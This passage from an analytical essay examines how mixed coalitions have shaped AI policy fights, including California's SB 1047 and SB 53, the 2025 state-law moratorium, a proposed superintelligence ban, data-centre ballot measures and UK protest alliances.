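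Researchers can compare bills that seem equally popular, but lobbyists often know things that aren't in the data, such as what a committee chair told them privately. Comparisons can also make coalitions look less effective than they are. An organisation that expects to win easily has no reason to look for partners, so coalitions may form more often around harder causes. This may partly explain why some early studies found that groups lobbying in coalitions did no better than others, or did worse.

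### The same allies, with and without a president

American prison reform offers a comparison that comes a little closer to an experiment, because much the same alliance failed once and then succeeded.

By 2015 many conservatives wanted shorter federal prison sentences. Libertarians objected to the power of the state, budget hawks objected to the cost of prisons, and evangelical groups believed prisoners could redeem themselves. Civil-rights groups on the left objected to mass imprisonment and to how heavily it fell on Black Americans. These reasons had little in common, but all of them supported shorter sentences. Both sides backed the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act, as did President Obama. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, never brought it to a vote because some Republican senators strongly opposed it.

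The First Step Act did better in 2018. The first version, which the House passed 360 to 59 in May, covered prison conditions and early release but not sentencing. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other civil-rights groups opposed it as too weak, although the activist Van Jones supported it. Senators then added four changes to sentencing. They cut some mandatory sentences for repeat drug offenders, for instance from life to 25 years, and gave judges more freedom to go below the minimum. They also stopped prosecutors from stacking long gun sentences in a single case, and let people sentenced under an older, much harsher rule on crack cocaine ask for a shorter term. The ACLU switched to supporting the bill, and the country's largest police union also endorsed it. The Senate passed it 87 to 12.

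The allies gave up a lot to pass the law. Except for the crack rule, the shorter sentences applied only to future cases, so a person already serving life under the old law still had to serve it. Conservative senators also lengthened the list of crimes that disqualify a prisoner from earning early release.

The main difference between 2015 and 2018 was that President Trump, urged by his son-in-law Jared Kushner, endorsed the bill in November 2018 and pressed McConnell for a vote. The coalition was not obviously broader than in 2015, but it was still useful because it had a bill ready and gave Republicans reasons of their own to vote for it. However, it could not get McConnell to hold a vote without help from a president of his party.

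### California rejects one bill and accepts another

AI safety advocates can make a similar comparison in California. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have regulated developers of the most expensive AI models. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power and liked the bill's plan for a public computing cluster. SAG-AFTRA, Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk also supported it. They agreed that companies should not be the only judges of whether their most powerful systems were safe.

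The bill's opponents were just as mixed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capitalists objected. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared it would harm academic research and open models, and Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress thought it would do more harm than good. They could all oppose this bill without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

The legislature passed the safety bill SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model in a risky use could be just as dangerous. Twelve days earlier, he had signed two bills restricting the use of digital copies of performers, so the actors' union SAG-AFTRA got protections it wanted even though the safety bill failed.

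Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and the company must publish it |
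| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalties | A share of the model's training cost, after serious harm | $1 million per violation |

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so the core of the coalition had hardly changed. But SB 53 was much weaker, and Anthropic endorsed it after being lukewarm about SB 1047. Newsom had also appointed an expert group after the veto, with Li among its leaders. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report, so Newsom could sign the bill as the product of his own process.

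Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his public message. The AI companies matter a great deal to California's economy, and many people expected him to run for president. Whatever his reasons, the advocates won much more by asking for less than by adding allies. SB 53 is still a real gain because companies that publish a safety plan can now face a penalty for breaking it, but the law would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

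### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. A national rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject is called federal pre-emption. Congress had no general AI law to replace the state laws, so most AI companies would have had neither to follow.

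The clause threatened many groups at once. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* announced a letter against it from 260 state legislators: 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state rules on chatbots, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law that protects their voices from imitation. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues that the clause was probably also unconstitutional. AI safety advocates feared losing the chance to pass bills like Wiener's. Very few of these people needed to believe anything about extinction to oppose the clause. They shared an instrumental goal, since each group wanted state laws for a different purpose.

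Republican senators tried to save the clause by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions for children and performers, but abandoned the deal within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause.

That number makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once he knew it would lose. Other senators who liked the idea also had no reason to vote for it when it was sure to fail. Republican leaders were also struggling to pass the budget itself and could lose only three Republican votes. They lost exactly three that day, and Vice President Vance had to break the tie. Dropping an unpopular clause that had little to do with the budget was an easy way to help it pass.

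State officials also had an interest in keeping their power. The almost even party split in the letter is what one would expect if legislators were defending their legislatures, whatever they thought about AI. So the coalition probably made the clause politically harder to keep, but the vote is very weak evidence of how many senators would support a law to restrain AI companies.

### Pre-emption comes back

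House leaders tried again late in 2025, looking for a way to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he used it to threaten some states with the loss of broadband funds. The coalition had beaten pre-emption in Congress twice, but it could not stop the president from acting without Congress. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the government still had to persuade judges.

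In 2026 the debate moved from whether to have national rules to what states would get in exchange for them. In March Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, proposed a national AI law. According to the Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, the bill would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users and require some companies to report job losses caused by AI. The "RICA" in the bill's acronym stands, in part, for "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". She evidently had no objection to a national standard, but had opposed a moratorium that would have left her state's musicians with nothing.

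There is also a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had defended the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, both published a summary of it. According to Obernolte's office, the draft would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. It also defines catastrophic risk and independent organisations that would verify developers' safety work. AI safety advocates have wanted these provisions for years.

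An offer like this is harder for a coalition to resist than the moratorium was. A safety advocate might give up state laws for strict national tests of the most powerful models, since one good law would serve her purpose. A state legislator has nothing to gain from that trade, and a parents' group would want to know what it did for children. The groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 dealt with this by asking for national standards that states could exceed. Every member of the coalition can support that request, but it denies the companies the single set of rules they most want from a deal.

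### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The act has two main parts, a permanent ban and a temporary pause (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The ban would cover any system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, set a lower bar. It covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, and a company could reasonably fear that this might soon describe an ordinary product. The new wording is better, but somebody would still have to decide which domains count. The bill would also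 prohibit systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would perform that many operations in about a month. Computing on that scale is far beyond a university laboratory but well within reach of dozens of companies. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

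Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through export controls and other means.

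The bill began with no Republican lead sponsor, only a Democrat and an independent who sits with the Democrats. More surprisingly, current employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome if AI development continues as it is.

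The most important absentee was Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. He gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary" and did not endorse the ban. He had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, and the Alliance's lawsuit two months later suggests that he did not object to every halt. He may have been unable to persuade his Republican audience to support a new cabinet department designed by two progressives.

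A narrower bill might do better with Republicans. Miotti says ControlAI has shown congressional offices in both parties a draft that would prohibit superintelligence without pausing other AI. He also quotes Vance's advice to AI companies: "if you’re building Frankenstein, stop." But in the week the Sanders bill appeared, Trump said at the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He thought the word was just a better name for AI, so it is unclear what he was promising to encourage.

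### What the midterms changed

The Democrats' victories in November made the bill's supporters more hopeful. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, a new regulator and a permanent ban, and Sanders asked the incoming majority to pass all of his proposals. But Landes (2026) pointed out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the bill were still in committee after the election. They will lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders has to introduce his again.

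The new Congress is friendlier to the ban, but passing it would still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even if all 56 Democrats supported the ban, it would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of both houses. That means 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and 290 representatives, up to 31 more than the Democrats have. Landes also doubts that every Democrat would vote for a law with 20-year prison sentences.

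In *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, published by LegBranch, Lorenz explains that a bill needs a different kind of support to be viable when different parties control different branches of government. A committee chair who expects a veto has little reason to spend time on a bill that only Democrats want, except to make a point before the next election. So if the advocates want a law while Trump is president, they need conservative allies more after the Democratic victory than before it.

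Bipartisan sponsorship does not guarantee that a bill will pass either. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models for government testing. Developers who did not comply would have to pay at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists cosponsors from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee, and no action after the day the bill went to committee. In September 2026 ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

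### A British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain on 8 September 2026, two weeks before the American bill. It had support from several parties and would also require the government to promote an international ban. Miotti, whose organisation campaigns for the bill, writes that shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation, more than 70 parliamentarians publicly asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it.

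Their request shows that the bill lacks government backing. The British government controls most of Parliament's time, and a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law unless ministers want it to. But a government with a majority can pass almost anything it supports, without facing a veto or a 60-vote rule. British campaigners therefore have to persuade far fewer people than American ones. The 70 signatures come from about one in twenty members of the two Houses, so they are useful mainly as pressure on Burnham.

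Miotti links the signatures to Coxon's warning three days earlier, and the timing supports that link. But the parliamentarians gave up as little by signing as the company heads had by signing the 2023 statement on extinction.

### Voting against data centres

The clearest popular victory over the AI industry in 2026 concerned data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and much of the internet, and had little to do with superintelligence. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters rejected data-centre development, and cites a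 campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies had outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

This was also a mixed coalition. Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), and a poll by Ohio Northern University found little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas (Fox 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). AI safety advocates may be wrong to count all these people as supporters.

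The voters' reasons suggest otherwise. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that people kept bringing up their utility bills. Other organisers talked about pollution, and about companies that put data centres in Black neighbourhoods without asking the residents. Betz (2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, written for the conservative audience of Fox Business. The two outlets have opposite politics but give much the same account, and neither mentions losing control of AI. Landes concludes that treating these votes as support for a ban on superintelligence "misrepresents both".

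The measures also do little to limit the most advanced AI. Many towns only capped electricity use, so headlines about bans were partly wrong. Four Ohio towns, for example, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The 10,000 chips from the earlier example would need roughly 15 megawatts, including their servers and cooling. A company could obey the cap in Defiance, Ohio, and still train a system there that the Sanders bill would pause. It could also build a bigger site in the next county.

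Local limits may even help companies that already have data centres. National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. It also advises developers that projects which pay for their own power infrastructure may fare better. If developers follow that advice, households get the stable electricity bills they voted for, and companies train the same models as before.

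Some politicians have tried to join the two causes. In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the 2023 pause letter and statements by Hassabis and Amodei about slowing down in support of the proposal. A national moratorium would slow AI development, since companies could not escape it by moving to another county. But it could lose many of its supporters if they were offered cheaper electricity, because that is all they want.

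Candidates have noticed the anger over data centres. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50 per cent to 45.1. Brown might have won anyway in a good year for Democrats. Even if data centres decided the race, voters elected him to do something about them, and he could do that without taking a position on superintelligence.

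### Why it is easier to block a law

Most of these cases fit a pattern in which mixed coalitions stop laws more easily than they pass them. People who share an objection can defeat a proposal without agreeing on anything else, because the law stays as it is if the proposal fails. To pass a law, they have to agree on one remedy and prefer it to doing nothing. The table gives an invented example of whether each of four allies would prefer a proposal to the existing law.

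| | Moratorium on state AI laws | National standards that replace state laws | National pause on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican governor | No | No | No |
| Parents' group | No | Yes | No |
| Union | No | No | Yes |
| Safety advocate | No | Yes | Yes |

All four would fight the moratorium together. Each of the other two proposals has the support of only half the coalition, and the governor would actively oppose both.

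A second explanation is that opponents of a bill in Congress need to stop it only once, whatever the allies think. The bill has to get through a committee, both houses and the president. If it had an even chance at each of those four stages, it would become law only one time in 16. On this account, even a coalition in perfect agreement would lose most of its bills.

The AI cases offer a little evidence for each explanation. Opponents of the 2025 moratorium could not rely on the usual obstacles to legislation, because the House had already passed it and it was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. They had to win a Senate vote to remove it, and they did so because senators with very different plans for AI all disliked it. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill supports the other explanation, because its sponsors agree on a remedy but the bill has not advanced.

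AI companies have the same advantage. The mixed group that fought SB 1047 agreed on an objection but not on a remedy, and it had to persuade only the governor. Advocates who want new laws usually have to win at every stage, so being able to block legislation helps them less than it helps an industry that is mostly content with current law. Blocking does give states time to act, as California did less than three months after the moratorium failed.

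Nearly all of the data-centre measures passed, even though they were laws, because a shared objection was enough. Voters decided each one in a single vote on whether to stop or limit something, with no committee or veto to follow. The ban on superintelligence has a similar appeal, because people can agree to forbid something without agreeing on how to regulate it. But its supporters can't put it to a single national vote, because the United States has no national referendum. About half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot, but a state's voters could ban superintelligence only for as long as Congress left the states free to do so.

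## Vague agreement, drift and loss of credibility

The campaigns against data centres won nearly all their local votes without doing much to limit the most advanced AI. A movement that AI safety advocates built themselves could also grow large but disappoint them. Its members might mean different things by its slogans, supporters of a more popular cause might take it over, or politicians might conclude that rich donors had manufactured its support.

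### Agreeing on a word

Members of a conflationary alliance unite around a word that they use in different senses. Andrew Critch coined the term in 2023, in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Over about ten years, he had asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". He remembers 17 different answers, including introspection, a sense of purpose and being awake. Almost everyone valued what they had in mind, so they could all agree that conscious beings deserve protection. When Critch told people what others had answered, most seemed surprised.

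His evidence is weak because he took few notes and wrote from memory years later. When people offered synonyms for consciousness, he also kept pressing them until they described how it works, which may have produced some of the variety in their answers. One reviewer marked the post down for its methods but thought the idea valuable, which seems right, because the mechanism is easy to follow without the interviews.

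Suppose that 100 organisations support "AI safety". Thirty mean preventing extinction, 40 mean stopping chatbots from harming children, and 30 mean keeping AI away from foreign spies. All 100 will sign a letter demanding that AI be safe, but once a bill defines the word, at most 40 of them get what they meant. Asking for a definition therefore threatens the alliance, which gives its members a reason to change the subject. Critch thinks they may do this deliberately or out of habit. A company can also provide whichever kind of safety is cheapest and say that it has listened.

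Members of a conflationary alliance may not know that they disagree, whereas people who make an incompletely theorized agreement can at least read the same bill and know what they have agreed to.

Critch mentions "safety" as a possible example but doesn't argue for it. Max Tegmark supplies some evidence in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). He divides the community into people who want their own company or country to build superintelligence safely before anyone else does, and people who want nobody to race. People from both groups signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Tegmark later offered the 2025 call for a prohibition to the chief executive of every leading American AI company, and none of them signed. One commenter welcomed the 2025 statement because it broke up a conflationary alliance.

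But someone can refuse to sign without wanting to race. Another commenter had signed in 2023 and liked the condition about scientific consensus, but did not want a decision this important to depend on public opinion. He pointed out that the public had once opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine.

"Pro-human" is at least as vague. A safety advocate may take it to mean that humans stay in control of machines, a union that people keep their jobs, and an archbishop that human beings have a dignity no machine can share. A company that hopes to cure cancer with AI could call itself pro-human too. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reduced this problem by listing principles, so endorsers can look up what the word commits them to, but the list doesn't help people who have seen only the slogan.

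### A joint march in London

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and a new group called Pull the Plug tested a mixed alliance by leading a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Pull the Plug's founders were a former story editor in the film industry and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group is mainly concerned with present harms. It wants the government to set up citizens' assemblies, in which juries of ordinary people hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI.

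Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, had noticed that people in AI safety tended to like joint protests in theory but had misgivings when they met the actual partners. He was excited about the joint protest with Pull the Plug and found that group's organisers sincere. Supporters of joint protests hoped that people with other worries about AI would strengthen the demands both groups shared.

One critic answered that advocates' main problem is that people don't understand the danger. People who hear about superintelligence tend to picture a better chatbot, not a system that could outmanoeuvre governments, and talking about present harms does nothing to correct them. He would feel differently if advocates already had a feasible policy that would greatly reduce the danger and needed only more supporters. But the measures he thinks would help are drastic, such as an international pause negotiated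 with China or a ban on private individuals owning more than eight AI chips. He expects politicians to adopt them only if the people involved have a fairly accurate picture of the danger.

In terms of the earlier formula, a drastic measure has a high cost c, so people support it only if they think it removes a lot of risk. This argument is strong for ministers, who would have to enforce a limit on chips and defend it to buyers, but weaker for protesters. An illustrator loses little if companies stop training larger models, so she can support a pause with only a vague idea of superintelligence. She may stop supporting it once the companies offer to pay illustrators for their work.

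Miller tried to prevent confusion by keeping the groups' brands distinct. PauseAI had its own sign-up page and separately demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause if all the others stopped too and independent auditors checked them. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarises the joint statement to the government, which asked for both citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research.

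The demands of PauseAI and Pull the Plug could conflict. PauseAI wants a pause in AI development, while Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide what happens. If an assembly heard the evidence and voted to continue building AI, Pull the Plug would have to accept the result and PauseAI would have to campaign against it.

### Who marched, and what they did next

The organisers and their allies gave different figures for how many people came. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers. Transformer put the peak at about 300 and reported Pull the Plug's estimate of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion at the end. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer wrote that she had marched with "thousands". Even the lowest figure was far above the few dozen people at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

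In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), Miller says that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. A commenter replied that this meant only about 150 people had come to ask for a pause, and questioned Miller's claim that PauseAI's protests were doubling in size roughly every seven months. Miller conceded that counting all 300 people might exaggerate the trend, but he thought 150 was too low because many had come for both groups. Even with separate sign-ups, he could not tell how many people wanted a pause.

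The word "pause" was vague too. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that the marchers were asking for one, and described the feeling as "a collective intake of breath". That is less specific than a demand for a verified halt to training frontier models. Transformer's reporter met picture-book authors and illustrators who were angry that AI companies had taken their work, people worried about water use, and a musician who wanted to license legitimate uses of AI and forbid the rest. But one participant with a degree in computational intelligence said he would rather not promote the extinction of humanity.

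By autumn the two groups had come to disagree about tactics. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes how members of Pull the Plug interrupted a dinner at a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was speaking. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, had told the February marchers that people from many perspectives had reached the same conclusion. In October he called such direct action "extremely counterproductive".

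PauseAI UK held a march in November. Hundreds came, and the marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked about extinction. Pull the Plug called a separate march for 5 December. Its announcement, *Let People Control AI*, covers misinformation, surveillance, data centres and harm to marginalised groups, but does not mention extinction. People who signed up could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. It is unclear why the groups marched separately, although Pull the Plug invited any organisation concerned about AI.

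The two causes had not separated completely, though. Pull the Plug was set up around present harms, but it was also recruiting people who feared catastrophe. One of the four people who disrupted the Nvidia dinner, a bartender called Emma, had joined the group after hearing about the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone.

### Leicht's case against a movement

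In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argues that advocates should not build a mass movement at all. He says that a vague idea and a specific demand draw people to a movement and hold it together, and that members judge the movement by its progress on the demand. If leaders change the demand, members feel betrayed and the movement may split.

AI safety advocates may have to change their demands often, because nobody knows for certain which policies will work and the technology keeps changing. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train models becomes less useful when companies improve their models by using more computing power to run them. Leicht thinks a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a training limit of 10^25 operations, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025.

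Members would also find it hard to tell whether they were winning, because nobody can count extinctions avoided. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show that all of these serve the same purpose. Some apparent victories for AI safety might even be setbacks, such as when a company stops releasing its best models but keeps using them internally.

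Leicht expects other causes to fill the gap. Many recruits will have joined because they dislike large companies or fear for their jobs, and these concerns come with clearer demands and more visible wins. If voters seem to want "AI regulation", a politician can also claim credit for almost any law about AI, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

He would prefer narrow organisations, each speaking for a particular group on an issue that group already cares about. His model is Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored both of Scott Wiener's bills in California and has also worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Other organisations could represent workers or artists. Narrow organisations would have less room to drift, and their mistakes would do less damage to AI safety organisations because the public would not see them as part of the same movement.

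This last advantage could easily turn into a weakness. If the same donors who worry about extinction funded the youth, workers' and artists' groups, a journalist who found out would have a better story than any about an openly declared movement. Narrow groups give advocates real protection only if their members would campaign without the money.

### Transformer's case for one

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that AI safety advocates need support from "normies", or people outside the AI world. For years the AI safety community saw little reason to talk to them and relied on experts and private meetings, which left an opening for industry lobbyists and populist politicians. Leading the Future, the industry's political fund, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Advocates are unlikely to match that, so they need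 allies who can bring votes.

Alex McCoy, who led outreach to the left for Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another and that the organised groups that show up will shape the law. He wants the movement to prioritise the people AI already affects most, because they will fight hardest. He calls jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a disease, which he identifies as a small group of billionaires and executives who answer to nobody. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, likewise defends taking "side roads" to reach that subject.

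The best reply to Leicht is that advocates had little to lose. Existential risk already came last among the public's concerns in the Seismic Foundation's research, so other causes could hardly push it lower. This reply was more convincing in the spring than after September, once Coxon's warning and the Sanders bill had put superintelligence on the agenda in Congress. A movement that had grown up around data centres might then have used its influence to address electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

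Transformer also suggests that a broad movement could prevent violence by giving angry people something useful to do. It points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. The idea is plausible, but the attack that prompted the article is evidence against it. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco house. The 20-year-old whom police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years, so he had already found a peaceful movement.

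Leicht told Transformer that there was a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution. His narrow organisations would not close the gap, because each would talk about its own issue.

### How the predictions have held up

Leicht wrote that the AI safety movement had no goal as ambitious as Brexit, which had united people who wanted it for very different reasons. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence, which is that kind of goal. It gave advocates a demand that is big enough to campaign on and does not go out of date whenever training methods change.

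The comparison with Brexit is also a warning about vagueness. "Leave" won the 2016 referendum by 52 per cent to 48. In 2019 the House of Commons rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times, and none of the alternatives it voted on won a majority. Britain eventually left, but many Leave voters did not get the version they wanted. People who agree to prohibit superintelligence could likewise get a different ban from the one they wanted once somebody has to define superintelligence.

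A year after Leicht used a limit of 10^25 operations as an example of an outdated demand, Sanders and Casar put that number in their bill. This seems to support his point about such demands, but they may simply have disagreed with him about the limit's purpose. They wanted a temporary pause across most of the industry, for which a low threshold makes sense.

The growth of PauseAI does not fit his account of drift. Formosa Deportiva reports that about 100 people a week were volunteering after the Hugging Face break-in, twice as many as before, and that 681 volunteered in the week of Coxon's warning. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) describes tens of thousands of people signing up in the same period, which presumably counts a looser kind of support. In both cases, the new supporters were responding to the danger that PauseAI's founders care about most. When Miller handed out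 leaflets in Brixton, though, he still heard plenty about schoolchildren's thinking skills and sloppy office work, and the people who mentioned "killing everyone" were mostly young.

Other causes have grown faster, but mostly outside PauseAI. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity best known for defending green-belt land, grew from 400 to 4,000 because of data centres. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* includes protests by the climate group Sunrise Movement and by campaigners against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. Each group took up AI because it affected a cause the group already supported. Nobody took these groups over from AI safety advocates, but a politician who wants to satisfy "the anti-AI movement" may well listen to them before the advocates.

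The clearest case of capture is Humans First, which set out to be nonpartisan and declared itself conservative a month later. In the other direction, several endorsers of the pro-human declaration signed the September letter to Senate leaders, which mentioned existential risk but left out most of their other demands. Leicht expected pressure from populist causes to be strongest in the run-up to the 2028 election, which has not yet begun.

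### Paying for public support

Astroturfing means passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous public movement. Leicht thinks advocates risk being accused of it even if most of their support is real. He believes the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed partly because senators thought ordinary voters opposed it. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed voters' phone calls as arranged by the donors. In his view, a politician who hears from 5,000 activists cares less about their votes than about the wider public mood they seem to reflect.

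A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that voters in her state really care about AI. The chance of a flood of calls to her office is 60 per cent if they do care and 10 per cent if they don't. When the calls come, she should raise her estimate to 72 per cent (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07)).

Suppose that a well-funded campaign makes a flood of calls 90 per cent likely if voters care and 60 per cent likely if they don't. The same flood should then raise her estimate only to 39 per cent, or 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42). The campaign has produced more calls, but each one is weaker evidence that voters care, even a call from someone who would have rung anyway.

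The Future of Life Institute took this risk in 2026, when it spent $8 million on an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". According to TAG24, the campaign targeted voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which the institute described as states where people already felt AI's economic impact. All five were also electing a senator that year, which may have been another reason to choose them. The campaign began around the time the institute published the pro-human declaration.

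The institute did not pretend to be anyone else, so this was advertising rather than astroturfing in the strict sense. The advertisements could still weaken later evidence of public concern, because a senator in Maine cannot tell which of her callers would have phoned without them. It is unclear whether the advertisements changed many minds.

Opponents hardly needed them as an excuse. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, has dismissed efforts to warn the public about AI as "propaganda" paid for with "dark money", according to Transformer. The complaint is strange because his side had raised far more. Even the $75 million that Leading the Future reported is more than nine times the cost of the institute's campaign. But senators become surer of what voters think from votes, not from how much the other side has raised, and the local campaigns against data centres won votes against a much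 richer industry.

Pull the Plug's funding is a more obvious weakness. Its organisers say that it has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, and several other campaigns also have money from people in technology. The backer may have an innocent reason for anonymity, such as fear of losing a job, but opponents can imagine worse ones. Even friendly observers may wonder where a campaign's money comes from. Robin Sloan enjoyed a protest of a few hundred people in San Francisco in July 2026, but in *Stop AI march* he asks who paid for the marching band.

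### When militants help and when they hurt

The radical flank effect is social scientists' term for how militants affect the success of moderates in the same movement. Militants may help moderates by making them seem reasonable in comparison, or harm them by leading the public to blame the whole movement for the militants' behaviour.

Brent Simpson tested this with Willer and Feinberg, who did the early experiments on moral reframing, in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, 2,772 participants learned about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, either animal rights or climate change. The researchers varied the other group's agenda and tactics but kept the description of the moderate group the same. When the other group used tactics such as destroying property or violence, participants saw the moderates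 as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

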